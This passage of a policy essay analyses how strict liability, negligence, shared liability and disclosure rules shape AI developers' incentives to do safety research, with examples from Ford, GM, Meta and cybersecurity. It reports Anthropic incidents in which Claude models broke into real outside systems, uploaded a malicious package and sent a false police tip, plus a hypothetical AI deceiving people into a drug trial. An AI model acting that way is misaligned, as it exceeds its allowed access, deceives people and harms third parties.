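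In *Led on the Wrong Track?*, Endres and Friehe found the same problem in a model of pollution. Polluters choose the innovation that is best for society under strict liability, but under negligence they may innovate too little, too much or in the wrong direction. Their *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law* uses another model to show that the incentive to innovate under negligence also depends on when officials set the standard and whether it is the same for every company.

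Real courts seldom make such calculations. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Customs change slowly, so a discovery may not raise the standard at once. But a company that keeps using the old filter until then still gains nothing for its $1 million.

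### When a company will study its own risks

Some research shows a company how dangerous its product is without giving it a new precaution. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) analysed a company that can pay for this knowledge before deciding how much care to take. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, he found that strict liability leads the company to seek as much information as society would want. He also found that under negligence the outcome depends on whether the court considers only the company's precautions or also its decision to investigate.

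Suppose there is an 80% chance that an accident with a new model would do $10 million of harm, and a 20% chance that it would do $100 million. The chance of an accident is 10%, and a $2 million precaution would halve it. The precaution is worth buying only if the model is the kind that would do $100 million of harm. A company that does not know which kind it has can reasonably skip the precaution, because the average harm from an accident is $28 million, and halving the chance of one saves only $1.4 million on average.

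A study that settled the question would be worth $0.6 million to society, because it would have a 20% chance of saving a net $3 million. Under strict liability, the company keeps the whole saving. If a court applies negligence and judges the company by existing knowledge, the company pays nothing as long as it stays ignorant. Doing the study would then only give it a 20% chance of having to spend $2 million, an expected loss of $0.4 million. A court can correct this by asking whether a reasonable company would have done the study, but then it has to judge research as well as precautions.

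A negligence rule can also lead companies to investigate too much. Kaplow and Shavell showed this in 1992 for companies that avoid all liability by meeting the standard. If an uninformed company has to take expensive precautions, it will spend a lot on evidence that justifies dropping them, because it does not pay for the extra accidents that follow.

These results assume that the company has no insurance and does not mind risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle relaxed both assumptions and found that, when insurance is available, the company can be better off without the information under either rule. An investigation might reveal that the company faces high costs, a possibility it could have insured against if it had stayed uninformed.

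Negligence does have one advantage in spreading knowledge. Teitelbaum and co-authors argue that when a court sets a standard of care for a newly discovered danger, other companies learn of the danger too. This helps known precautions spread, much as the early federal car standards did, but it does not reward anyone for making the discovery.

### The state-of-the-art defence

The state-of-the-art defence excuses a company that could not have discovered or avoided the danger with existing knowledge. Negligence has much the same effect, because a company is not negligent for failing to take a precaution that nobody has invented. Under strict liability, lawmakers have to choose whether to allow the defence. The European Union's product liability directive allows a form of it.

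A broad version of the defence removes most of strict liability's advantage for research. In the filter example, the company could argue that no known precaution would have prevented the remaining accidents. It would then pay $3 million without research and $5 million with the better filter, the same amounts as under negligence.

The incentive to do research also depends on whose knowledge the law considers. If it considers only what the company itself knew, the company benefits from staying ignorant. If it considers the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, the company has to keep up with other people's research but still gains nothing by adding to it.

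In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objects to a related proposal that Anthropic made in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers. Anthropic wrote that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and this contributed to the harm. The same letter said that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". Weil argues that if best practices are still being researched, following them may not be enough to protect anyone. He wants developers to pay for harm even if they followed best practice. A company with no adequate safeguard would then have to consider waiting until safety techniques or tools for understanding models improve, and it would have a reason to fund that work.

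One argument for the defence is fairness, because a company cannot act on knowledge that nobody has. There is also modelling evidence that stricter liability can delay safety work. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, simulated a single company developing self-driving cars, using figures from the American car market. Strict liability made the cars safer in the long run but reduced early investment in safety and slowed their spread. Liability based on negligence encouraged early investment without harming long-term safety. The model includes no competing companies, so it leaves out the racing that worries many people about AI, but it suggests that the strictest rule may not always produce the most research.

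### When the harm is larger than the company

All these comparisons change if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Its cost under strict liability is then x + p(x) × A, where A is the value of everything it owns, however large the harm. Ramakrishnan gives an example in a footnote to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety regimes, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it adopts none of them.

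| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Company's total cost under strict liability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Society gains most from the comprehensive regime, but strict liability leads the company to buy only the basic one. Going from basic to advanced would cost the company $40 million and save it $25 million, because most of the harm prevented would have fallen on victims the company could never compensate.

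A negligence rule can do better. If courts are certain to excuse a company that adopts the advanced regime, the company can avoid liability by spending $50 million. Its cheapest alternative, adopting the basic regime and risking its assets, costs $60 million, so it complies. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million and the alternative still costs $60 million, so the company ignores the standard. Courts would therefore get more safety by requiring the advanced regime than by requiring the comprehensive one, even though the comprehensive regime is ideal.

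Ramakrishnan is more hopeful about this example. He thinks negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, and that its strength depends on how closely verdicts follow the reduction in risk. He is right about the advanced regime. If courts were certain to condemn the basic regime, the company would choose the advanced one as long as its chance of losing in court under that regime was below 40%. But his claim does not hold for the comprehensive regime, which costs $190 million more than the basic one. The company can save at most $50 million in expected damages, so no pattern of verdicts would make the extra spending worthwhile.

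He may still be right about real companies. Directors may fear bankruptcy more than these averages imply. Ramakrishnan also points out that negligence lets a company's lawyers argue for caution on the grounds that good safety work might save the company in court, an argument they cannot make under strict liability.

A richer company would also behave differently. With more than $30 billion to lose, it would obey a negligence standard that required the comprehensive regime, but strict liability would lead it to choose that regime only if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose. Trout thought the large established developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, and strict liability would lead a company with that much to lose to choose the advanced regime.

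Suppose research then cuts the price of the comprehensive regime from $200 million to $40 million. Under strict liability, the company switches to it, and its total cost falls from $60 million to $45 million. Under a negligence standard set at the comprehensive regime, the company starts to comply, and its total cost falls from $60 million to $40 million. In both cases, the cost to society falls from $2.01 billion to $240 million.

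| Who gains from the research | Gain |
|---|---|
| Company under strict liability | $15 million |
| Company under negligence, standard set at the comprehensive regime | $20 million |
| Society | $1.77 billion |

The company would reject a research project costing $25 million under either rule, even though the project would be worth about 70 times that to society. If the company could pay for the full harm, strict liability would have led it to buy the comprehensive regime from the start, and the research would then be worth $160 million to both the company and society. The gap between the research's value to the company and its value to society in this example comes entirely from the company's inability to pay, before counting any benefit that spills over to rivals.

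A developer in this position also has no financial reason under strict liability to make a catastrophe smaller. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage and the other with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. A company worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either catastrophe, so it will choose whichever release is more profitable. He adds that a company that has already caused huge harm may take wild risks before the case reaches judgment, because only a very large profit could save it.

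### The dispute over strict liability

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst catastrophes. He would combine strict liability with punitive damages for what he calls uninsurable risk, the chance of a harm too large for any court to make anyone pay for. A company would pay these damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part when it cannot recruit enough of them honestly. Some participants suffer serious side effects and sue. Their injuries are limited, but similar deception by a more capable system could be disastrous. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk as well as for the injuries.

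This works only if such warning shots are common. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the most that insurance could pay, but only ten times larger if there are ten. With insurance of $20 billion, those limits are $20 trillion and $200 billion. The company in Ramakrishnan's example has only $5 billion, so it would take at least 40 warning shots per catastrophe to make it account for the full $200 billion, and each award would take all its assets.

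The scheme would directly create demand for research on estimating how large a catastrophe a system might have caused, because courts would need those estimates. Weil wants safety researchers to make methods for producing them a priority. The scheme could also misdirect research, because a company might learn to prevent the small, visible failures that lead to lawsuits without fixing the underlying fault. A court would have to ask whether the measures that prevent the small accident would also prevent the large one.

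American courts normally award punitive damages only for outrageous or reckless conduct, so Weil's plan would probably need legislation. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state bill written for the Future of Life Institute, is narrower and would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence (Future of Life Institute, 2026). But the bill covers only catastrophic harms, which developers are least able to pay for, so strict liability for those harms does the least to encourage research.

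Ramakrishnan defends negligence and disagrees with Weil's view that courts will ask only whether a developer took the usual precautions, not whether it should have released the model at all. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows to be too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer that says it could not have predicted what its model would do. He found no case in which a developer had tried this argument after its model misbehaved dangerously.

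Developers have claimed that they took reasonable precautions. After the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, his estate alleged that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including with state-of-the-art tests of its effect on mental health. Both sides are arguing about whether OpenAI took reasonable care, so a lawsuit like this gives companies little reason to invent new tests.

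Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine to help victims who have little evidence. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or violates a clear expectation of safety, the jury could find the developer negligent without further proof. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. This would bring negligence closer to strict liability for the most alarming behaviour. A developer would then have some reason to study failures that no known precaution prevents, but could still avoid liability by showing a good safety record.

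Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for harm to outsiders but doesn't reward them for benefits to outsiders. A model that finds software flaws may help thousands of defenders and a few attackers. A developer that released such a model with open weights would pay for the attacks and earn nothing from the better defences. Independent safety research is another benefit he lists, and academics depend on open-weight models for much of it. Strict liability could therefore give companies more reason to do research but leave universities with fewer open-weight models to study.

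Weil also points out that a victim has to show the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, which is difficult with a system nobody understands. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. If a manufacturer gave no warning, for example, a court may presume that the victim would have heeded one. That may work for a standard test that a company skipped, but it is much less likely to work for research that a company never did, because nobody can say what the research would have found. Strict liability avoids this problem. I think that makes it the better rule for research when a developer can pay for the harm, provided lawmakers leave out a broad state-of-the-art defence.

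Dean Ball, a policy analyst, doubts that liability of any kind does much to prevent catastrophes. His Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* refers to empirical evidence, without describing it, that liability alone is only a weak incentive to reduce extreme risks. He says that managers tend to avoid thinking about such enormous costs, and that nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. Trout had a similar intuition about the heads of OpenAI and xAI. If they are right, even a company rich enough to pay every claim might respond less than the worked example predicts.

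Ball also worries that lawsuits will slow innovation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. The law would protect certified developers from claims over their customers' misuse. If certification required only current best practice, this protection would remove the threat of those claims without giving companies a reason to do more. The certifying bodies would have to keep making their tests harder, as IIHS did with its crash tests.

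Despite their dispute, both lawyers think liability alone is not enough. Weil writes that developers will probably underinvest in safety research even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause, and he suggests prizes and subsidies. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after harm occurs are inadequate and can discourage companies from investigating risks, so he wants regulation as well.

### Making rivals share the bill

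*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a rule that would address spillovers directly. If one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer would then have a financial reason to make its rivals safer, including by sharing any safety tool it invented. Friedman borrows the idea from the state funds that make insurance companies pay an insolvent rival's claims.

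Suppose there are five developers like the one in Ramakrishnan's example, all strictly liable, and the law caps each rival's contribution at $1 billion per catastrophe. Each developer adopts the basic regime. It pays $10 million for safety, expects to lose $50 million through its own accidents and expects to contribute $40 million toward the cost of other companies' accidents, a total of $100 million. One developer then finds a way to provide the comprehensive regime for $40 million and shares it. The others adopt it because it saves them money too, and the inventor's total cost falls to $49 million.

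The discovery is worth $51 million to its inventor, compared with $15 million under ordinary strict liability. The extra $36 million comes entirely from rivals using the method, so it would be a mistake for the inventor to charge them for it or hide it. The incentive is much larger, but the inventor still receives less than 1% of the $8.85 billion that society gains from the discovery.

Each developer would still prefer a rival to pay for the research. Friedman expects developers to solve this with agreements to develop and share safety tools, and would exempt these agreements from competition law if necessary. The exemption would need careful limits, or it could protect an agreement to hold back new precautions, like the one the Justice Department alleged among carmakers in 1969.

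Friedman would base each company's share on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, number of model parameters and AI revenue. These measures mostly reflect size, so a large developer that made its models much safer would still owe a large share. The formula would not reward its research unless it also took account of safety.

A company may also take more risks if others share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has paid out everything it has, so that it has as much to lose as before. But he is unsure that this would suit AI, because it could bankrupt a developer that was close to an important safety discovery and leave its staff and technology to a less careful buyer.

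As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme also needs an effective liability rule, since companies would only have to share damages that a court imposes. And the scheme would not raise enough money to cover the largest disasters. In the example, the five companies would pay $9 billion of the $200 billion in damages.

Subsidies are a simpler way to deal with spillovers. In *It's All in the Mix!*, Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen (2014) used a model of pollution to show that either strict liability or negligence, combined with the right research subsidy, can produce the best level of both pollution and innovation. This result assumes the government has complete information, which no government has about AI. Without a subsidy, the choice of rule matters more. In *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008) found that spillovers distort innovation less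 under negligence than under strict liability if the standard of care is close to the best achievable level.

### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Many AI products involve at least two companies, a developer that trains the model and a deployer that builds a service with it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing deployers. In its example, the deployers are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

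The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, and then bargains with each deployer over the fee for its model. The deployers can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b and β describe how costly accidents are and how quickly more data reduces them. The developer's training helps every deployer, while a deployer's own training helps only itself.

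Tsoy finds that competition generally leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit. The developer may invest too little, because the fees do not fully reward it for the benefit it creates. In the main version of the model, only deployers pay for accidents. Tsoy reports that a version with a liable developer is similar.

An invented example suggests why shifting liability to the developer may change so little. Five travel agencies each expect to lose $10 million a year to chatbot accidents, and the developer could halve these losses for $14 million. This would save $25 million in total, but if bargaining splits the saving equally, the developer receives only $12.5 million in higher fees and does not invest. If the law instead makes the developer pay for the accidents, it raises its fees to cover the expected damages. If it later makes the model safer, the agencies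 bargain for lower fees and again take half of the saving, so the developer still gains only $12.5 million.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model deals with smaller errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and the investment it describes is closer to care than to research. It also includes minimum safety levels, which increase investment whether they apply to developers or deployers. Levels that are too strict may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

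Fees pass liability along properly only if both companies can pay for the harm. A travel agency with $2 million will not demand a $10 million discount to cover damages it could never pay, so the fee will not reflect the full risk and the developer will have less reason to reduce that risk. The Future of Life Institute says developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses.

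*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), another model bill for the institute, would authorise joint and several liability across the supply chain, so a victim could claim the whole loss from any of the companies responsible. The companies could still divide the cost by contract, but the developer could not escape liability by selling through a deployer with no money. This matters for research because the developer is usually the only company that can study and change the inside of the model. Product liability would still leave a gap before any sale. Ramakrishnan notes that it generally does not cover a model stolen from a developer's computers, or one that causes harm while the developer is using it internally, whereas negligence covers both.

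## Stopping liability from rewarding ignorance

In Shavell's model, a strictly liable company seeks as much information about its risks as society would want. The model assumes that the company pays for all the harm it causes, whatever it knows. But in a real lawsuit, the victims have to prove their case, and the company's own research may be their best evidence, so a company that never did the research may pay less.

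### How research becomes evidence

Research leaves records, such as test results, emails and draft reports. Victims who sue can demand these records and use them to prove that the product can cause the injury they suffered. The records may also prove that the company knew about the danger, which can add punitive damages to the compensation it owes. A company that cares only about money may therefore decide not to research whether its product is dangerous.

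This can happen even under strict liability. In an invented example, a developer expects its model to cause $100 million of harm. If it does no research, victims will be able to prove the model's responsibility for only 20% of the harm, so the developer expects to pay $20 million. For $5 million, it could study the problem and make a change that halves the harm. But the study would also help victims prove the model's responsibility for 60% of the remaining $50 million, so the developer would pay $30 million in damages on top of the $5 million. Society would gain $45 million from the study, but the developer would lose $15 million.

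Ramakrishnan points out that companies have reasons to avoid such research even without lawsuits, because bad findings damage their reputation and attract scrutiny. He thinks lawsuits make this worse and AI is an especially troubling case. Regulators push the makers of cars and chemicals to test their products and report dangers. He sees no comparable system for AI, although California and New York now make frontier developers disclose some of their safety procedures. Society also depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks, because they employ so many of the leading experts.

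In his view, the problem is worse in some ways under strict liability and in others under negligence. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, so research showing that the model can cause harm is especially costly to the company. Under negligence, an internal warning can decide whether the company is liable at all. Such a warning still matters under strict liability, because it can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

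A developer can also make evidence harder to find by releasing a model's weights. If criminals attack a computer network using a model on the developer's own service, the developer's logs may show what they did. If they download an open-weight model instead, their victims may never be able to prove which model the attackers used. This gives the developer a reason to choose the open-weight release, which is riskier. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence provides some protection against this incentive, because a court can find the choice of release unreasonable, whereas strict liability has no such check.

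Records can help the company too. In the Raine case, OpenAI said GPT-4o, the model involved, had passed its safety tests, and pointed to a published scorecard. The estate used the same tests against the company, alleging that its chief executive had overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers. It cites research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and found that good risk management records can reduce a company's liability. This is better evidence that documenting precautions lowers liability than that documenting research does. A record of following a sound procedure is a good defence, but a study that discovers a new danger may leave the company with a documented problem and no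 solution.

### Fuel tanks and toxic chemicals

Carmakers learned from lawsuits over fuel tanks how damaging their internal research could be in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager burned in a Ford Pinto, and the judge cut this to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, relying partly on Ford's crash tests, which had shown that the tank was weak.

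In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz explained that the judge kept the jury from seeing the Ford memo for which many people remember the case. Ford had written it for NHTSA about rollovers in cars of every make. In it, Ford weighed the cost of preventing fires against a value of about $200,000 per life.

General Motors also had a cost analysis. The Center for Auto Safety's *GM Side Saddle Gas Tank Fires* reports that GM employee Edward Ivey concluded it was not worth spending more than $2.20 per vehicle to prevent a death by fire. The Center campaigned for a recall of GM's pickup trucks with fuel tanks outside the frame. When a lawyer asked Ivey under oath whether he could think of a more dangerous place for the tanks, he suggested the front bumper. GM had also crashed 22 pickups in 1981–83 to develop a safer design, and its critics later quoted the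 finding that the tanks "split like melons".

In 1993 a jury ordered GM to pay $101 million in punitive damages over one of these trucks. An appeals court reversed the verdict because of how the lawyers had presented evidence of other accidents, but said the amount was not unreasonable. GM settled that case, and it settled at least 11 others for $100 million.

Ford and GM both did the research and went on selling the vehicles. Executives elsewhere could have concluded that they should act on bad findings or avoid having any. A later class-action settlement suggests that GM still had reason to avoid such findings. GM agreed to pay $4.1 million for research on fuel safety, but the money could not go to research on these pickups. The owners' lawyers set up a separate $1 million fund, and its researchers developed a replacement tank that could withstand a side impact at 50 miles an hour.

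The incentive to stay ignorant may be stronger for toxic chemicals, because cancer has many possible causes and victims often need scientific studies to link it to one product. Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that making victims prove causation rewards manufacturers who do not test. Margaret Berger explained in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997) why a company might rationally conclude that testing and disclosure were against its interests. Both papers make legal arguments and do not measure how much testing companies avoided. Some claims against AI developers face the same difficulty, because a suicide can have many causes besides a chatbot.

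### Investigations run by lawyers

Cybersecurity offers more direct evidence that fear of lawsuits changes how companies investigate. After a break-in, a company often hires a law firm, which hires the technical investigators. American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients (attorney-client privilege) and gives similar protection to material prepared for a lawsuit, so putting lawyers in charge may keep the findings out of court.

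*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to document all the mistakes. When lawyers did want a report, they shaped its wording, and one asked for no adjectives or adverbs. Several wanted to avoid written recommendations, because the client might not follow them. Some lawyers also tried to prevent reports of glaring weaknesses before any break-in had happened.

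Two court rulings, one in 2020 and one in 2021, made lawyers less confident that they could keep such reports confidential. Before the ruling against the bank Capital One, one lawyer obtained a written report in about 75% of cases. Afterwards, at least 75% of the lawyer's cases had none. The ruling should have given victims more evidence, but it led investigators to write less down. In 2025, *Privilege Under Pressure*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, still advised companies to consider who should receive updates on an investigation.

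Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common these practices are or prove what causes them. Still, the timing of the change after the Capital One ruling supports their explanation. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, their report, argues for an AI insurance industry, which would need data on incidents, but this does not weaken the evidence from cybersecurity.

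### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, studied how its products affected teenagers, and the findings became evidence against it. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025, describes messages that Meta's researchers exchanged after a large group of lawsuits began. According to these messages, Meta's lawyers had advised the researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their research because it could increase the company's liability.

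The judge ruled that Meta could not keep four documents confidential, because privilege does not protect legal advice that furthers a fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause to believe that the advice had done so. Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

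The question is not settled. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused to apply the same exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which led a coalition asking the D.C. Court of Appeals to reverse the ruling against Meta, the court let it stand in July 2026 because it was not a clear and indisputable error.

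In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a social media harms trial. It awarded a young woman $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta has appealed. The woman's lawyers say they showed the jury messages in which an employee said Instagram was "like a drug" (The Lanier Law Firm, *Jury Hits Meta and YouTube with $3 Million Compensatory Verdict*).

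In August, lawyers for 29 states told another court that Meta had covered up research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). Less than ten days after the trial began, Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $17.1 billion and to restrict teenagers' use of its apps late at night. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who credited the settlement to both the "devastating evidence" at trial and pending legislation in California.

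Nobody can tell how much of the $17.1 billion was due to the research. A company that had never studied teenagers would have had no findings to defend in court, which is a reason to stay ignorant. But once the research existed, Meta's attempt to limit it gave its opponents a second accusation and may have lost Meta the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice.

### What disclosure cost Anthropic

Anthropic has published some of its own failures. Between July and September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly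 and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions by its models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

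The visible harms to Anthropic were embarrassment, criticism from the police and a restriction on the company's own research. Anthropic also gave any future plaintiff a public record of what it knew and when. But it could explain the incidents in its own words and show how it had responded, which might help it argue in court that it took reasonable care. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, so Anthropic did not look uniquely careless.

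These disclosures show that a developer will sometimes publish damaging findings, but they are a weak test of whether liability discourages disclosure. The reported harm was small, so few people had much to sue for. The companies whose systems the models entered might also have discovered the intrusions themselves, and silence could then have looked like a cover-up. A developer has much more to lose by publishing a study that links its chatbot to hundreds of suicides, especially if nobody else could have made the link.

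### Making ignorance expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests four changes that legislatures could consider. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or did not make a reasonable effort to do so. It could also owe them if it had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers could be personally liable if the developer had not hired such experts. The developer and its managers could face similar penalties for not using a precaution that a comparable developer already used, if that precaution might have prevented the catastrophe.

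An advantage of extra damages is that officials do not have to decide in advance what every company should study. But a victim has to win the case to collect them, and the developer's ignorance makes winning less likely. In the invented example, the developer pays $20 million if it does no study and $35 million if it does one, so damages for failing to investigate would have to be more than 1.75 times the normal amount to make the study the less expensive choice. If the study also led juries to award punitive damages equal to the compensation, the developer's cost with the study would rise to $65 million, and even triple damages for ignorance would not be enough.

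Outside experts can find problems that a company would rather overlook, but they may not be very independent of it. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading testing organisations, and that these organisations depend on the developers for access to models. A court would have to check who chose the experts and whether they could publish their findings.

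The penalty for not using a rival's precaution would spread new discoveries quickly, but it rewards care more than research because a company can comply by copying. It could also give companies a reason to agree to hold back expensive precautions.

Wagner and Berger proposed changing what victims have to prove. Wagner would require a manufacturer that had not done basic safety tests to prove that its product did not cause the injury. Berger would drop the requirement to prove that a product can cause the victim's disease, and base liability on the company's failure to develop and share important information about risk. Either rule would reduce the reward for ignorance. But companies might have to pay for injuries they did not cause, and courts would have to decide how much testing was enough, which might lead a company to do only that minimum.

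The table shows several remedies applied to the invented example, assuming that a presumption against a company that did no study would help victims as much as the study itself would.

| Rule | Developer's cost without a study | Developer's cost with a study and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $20 million | $35 million |
| Double damages if the developer did not investigate | $40 million | $35 million |
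| Presumption of causation if the developer did not investigate | $60 million | $35 million |
| Study kept out of court | $20 million | $15 million |

Double damages would have little effect on a developer that could not pay even ordinary ones. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to investigate, under independent supervision.

### Keeping some findings out of court

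Confidentiality has the opposite drawback. In the last row of the table, the developer does the study, but victims recover only $10 million of their $50 million in losses, compared with $30 million if they could use the study. They are still better off than if the developer had stayed ignorant, because their uncompensated losses fall from $80 million to $40 million. But the law would prevent a company's own findings from being used against it, even if the company kept the study secret and fixed nothing.

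Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it has learned. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

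Such a database could collect many small failures that never lead to a lawsuit. However, there are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so readers might easily guess which company had sent a report. Also, the aviation system mainly protects individuals from their regulator, while an AI company may be more worried about lawsuits. Anonymous reporting would therefore need rules on what victims can demand in court, which Trout and colleagues also want governments to change.

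Hospitals have legal protection of this kind. Under a 2005 federal law, analyses they prepare for specialist patient safety organisations are generally confidential and cannot be used in most lawsuits. The protection does not cover a patient's medical records, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar division for cybersecurity. A company's investigation would be confidential whether or not a lawyer ran it, but the company would have to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis.

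This looks like the best model for AI incidents. A developer would have to keep and hand over logs, test results and a factual account of the failure, while its staff could write frankly about causes and improvements. The law would have to define the boundary carefully, because a company could relabel ordinary business documents as safety reviews. It could also protect the analysis only if the developer sends it to an independent body, so that other developers could learn from it.

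### Protecting employees and requiring disclosure

Employees can reveal findings that a company hides. Euronews' *Meta 'knew and did nothing,' whistleblower reveals in child safety trial* (2026) reported one whistleblower's account from the August trial. California's 2025 law on frontier AI bans retaliation against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It protects employees who work on the most serious incidents, so it may not cover a researcher studying everyday harm to chatbot users.

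Protecting employees who reveal a company's findings costs little and makes a cover-up riskier. But employees cannot reveal research that nobody did, and a company that fears leaks may show its findings to fewer people, which would make it harder for engineers to fix any problems found.

Compulsory disclosure would apply even when no employee is willing to speak. It gives customers, insurers and rival developers useful information, but it can also discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) presents a model in which companies can choose whether to test, and a company has more reason to test if it may keep bad results secret.

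Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or flawed, and a test costs $1 million. Customers will pay $30 million for a model they know is safe, $10 million for one they know is flawed and $20 million for one they know nobody has tested. If the company must publish the result, it earns an average of $19 million with a test, after paying for the test, and $20 million without one, so it does better not to test. If the company may stay silent, customers cannot tell a bad result from no test, and might pay $16 million for a model with no published result. The company then earns an average of $22 million with a test, after paying for the test, and $16 million without one.

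Voluntary disclosure therefore leads to more testing than mandatory disclosure but lets companies hide bad results, and either rule can be better for society. In the model, the two rules have the same effect under strict liability, because customers who expect full compensation do not care about the risk. This equivalence would not hold for AI if victims struggled to prove what had harmed them. A duty to test would stop companies from choosing to stay ignorant, but only about dangers that officials already know to include.

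### Signs that companies are avoiding knowledge

Regulators could ask who commissions a developer's safety investigations and how many end in a written report. Warning signs would include lawyers controlling a growing share of investigations, fewer reports with recommendations, incident reports that describe an outcome without a cause, and incidents that outsiders discover before the company discloses them. Formal compliance would not rule out a problem. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where companies and officials followed formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

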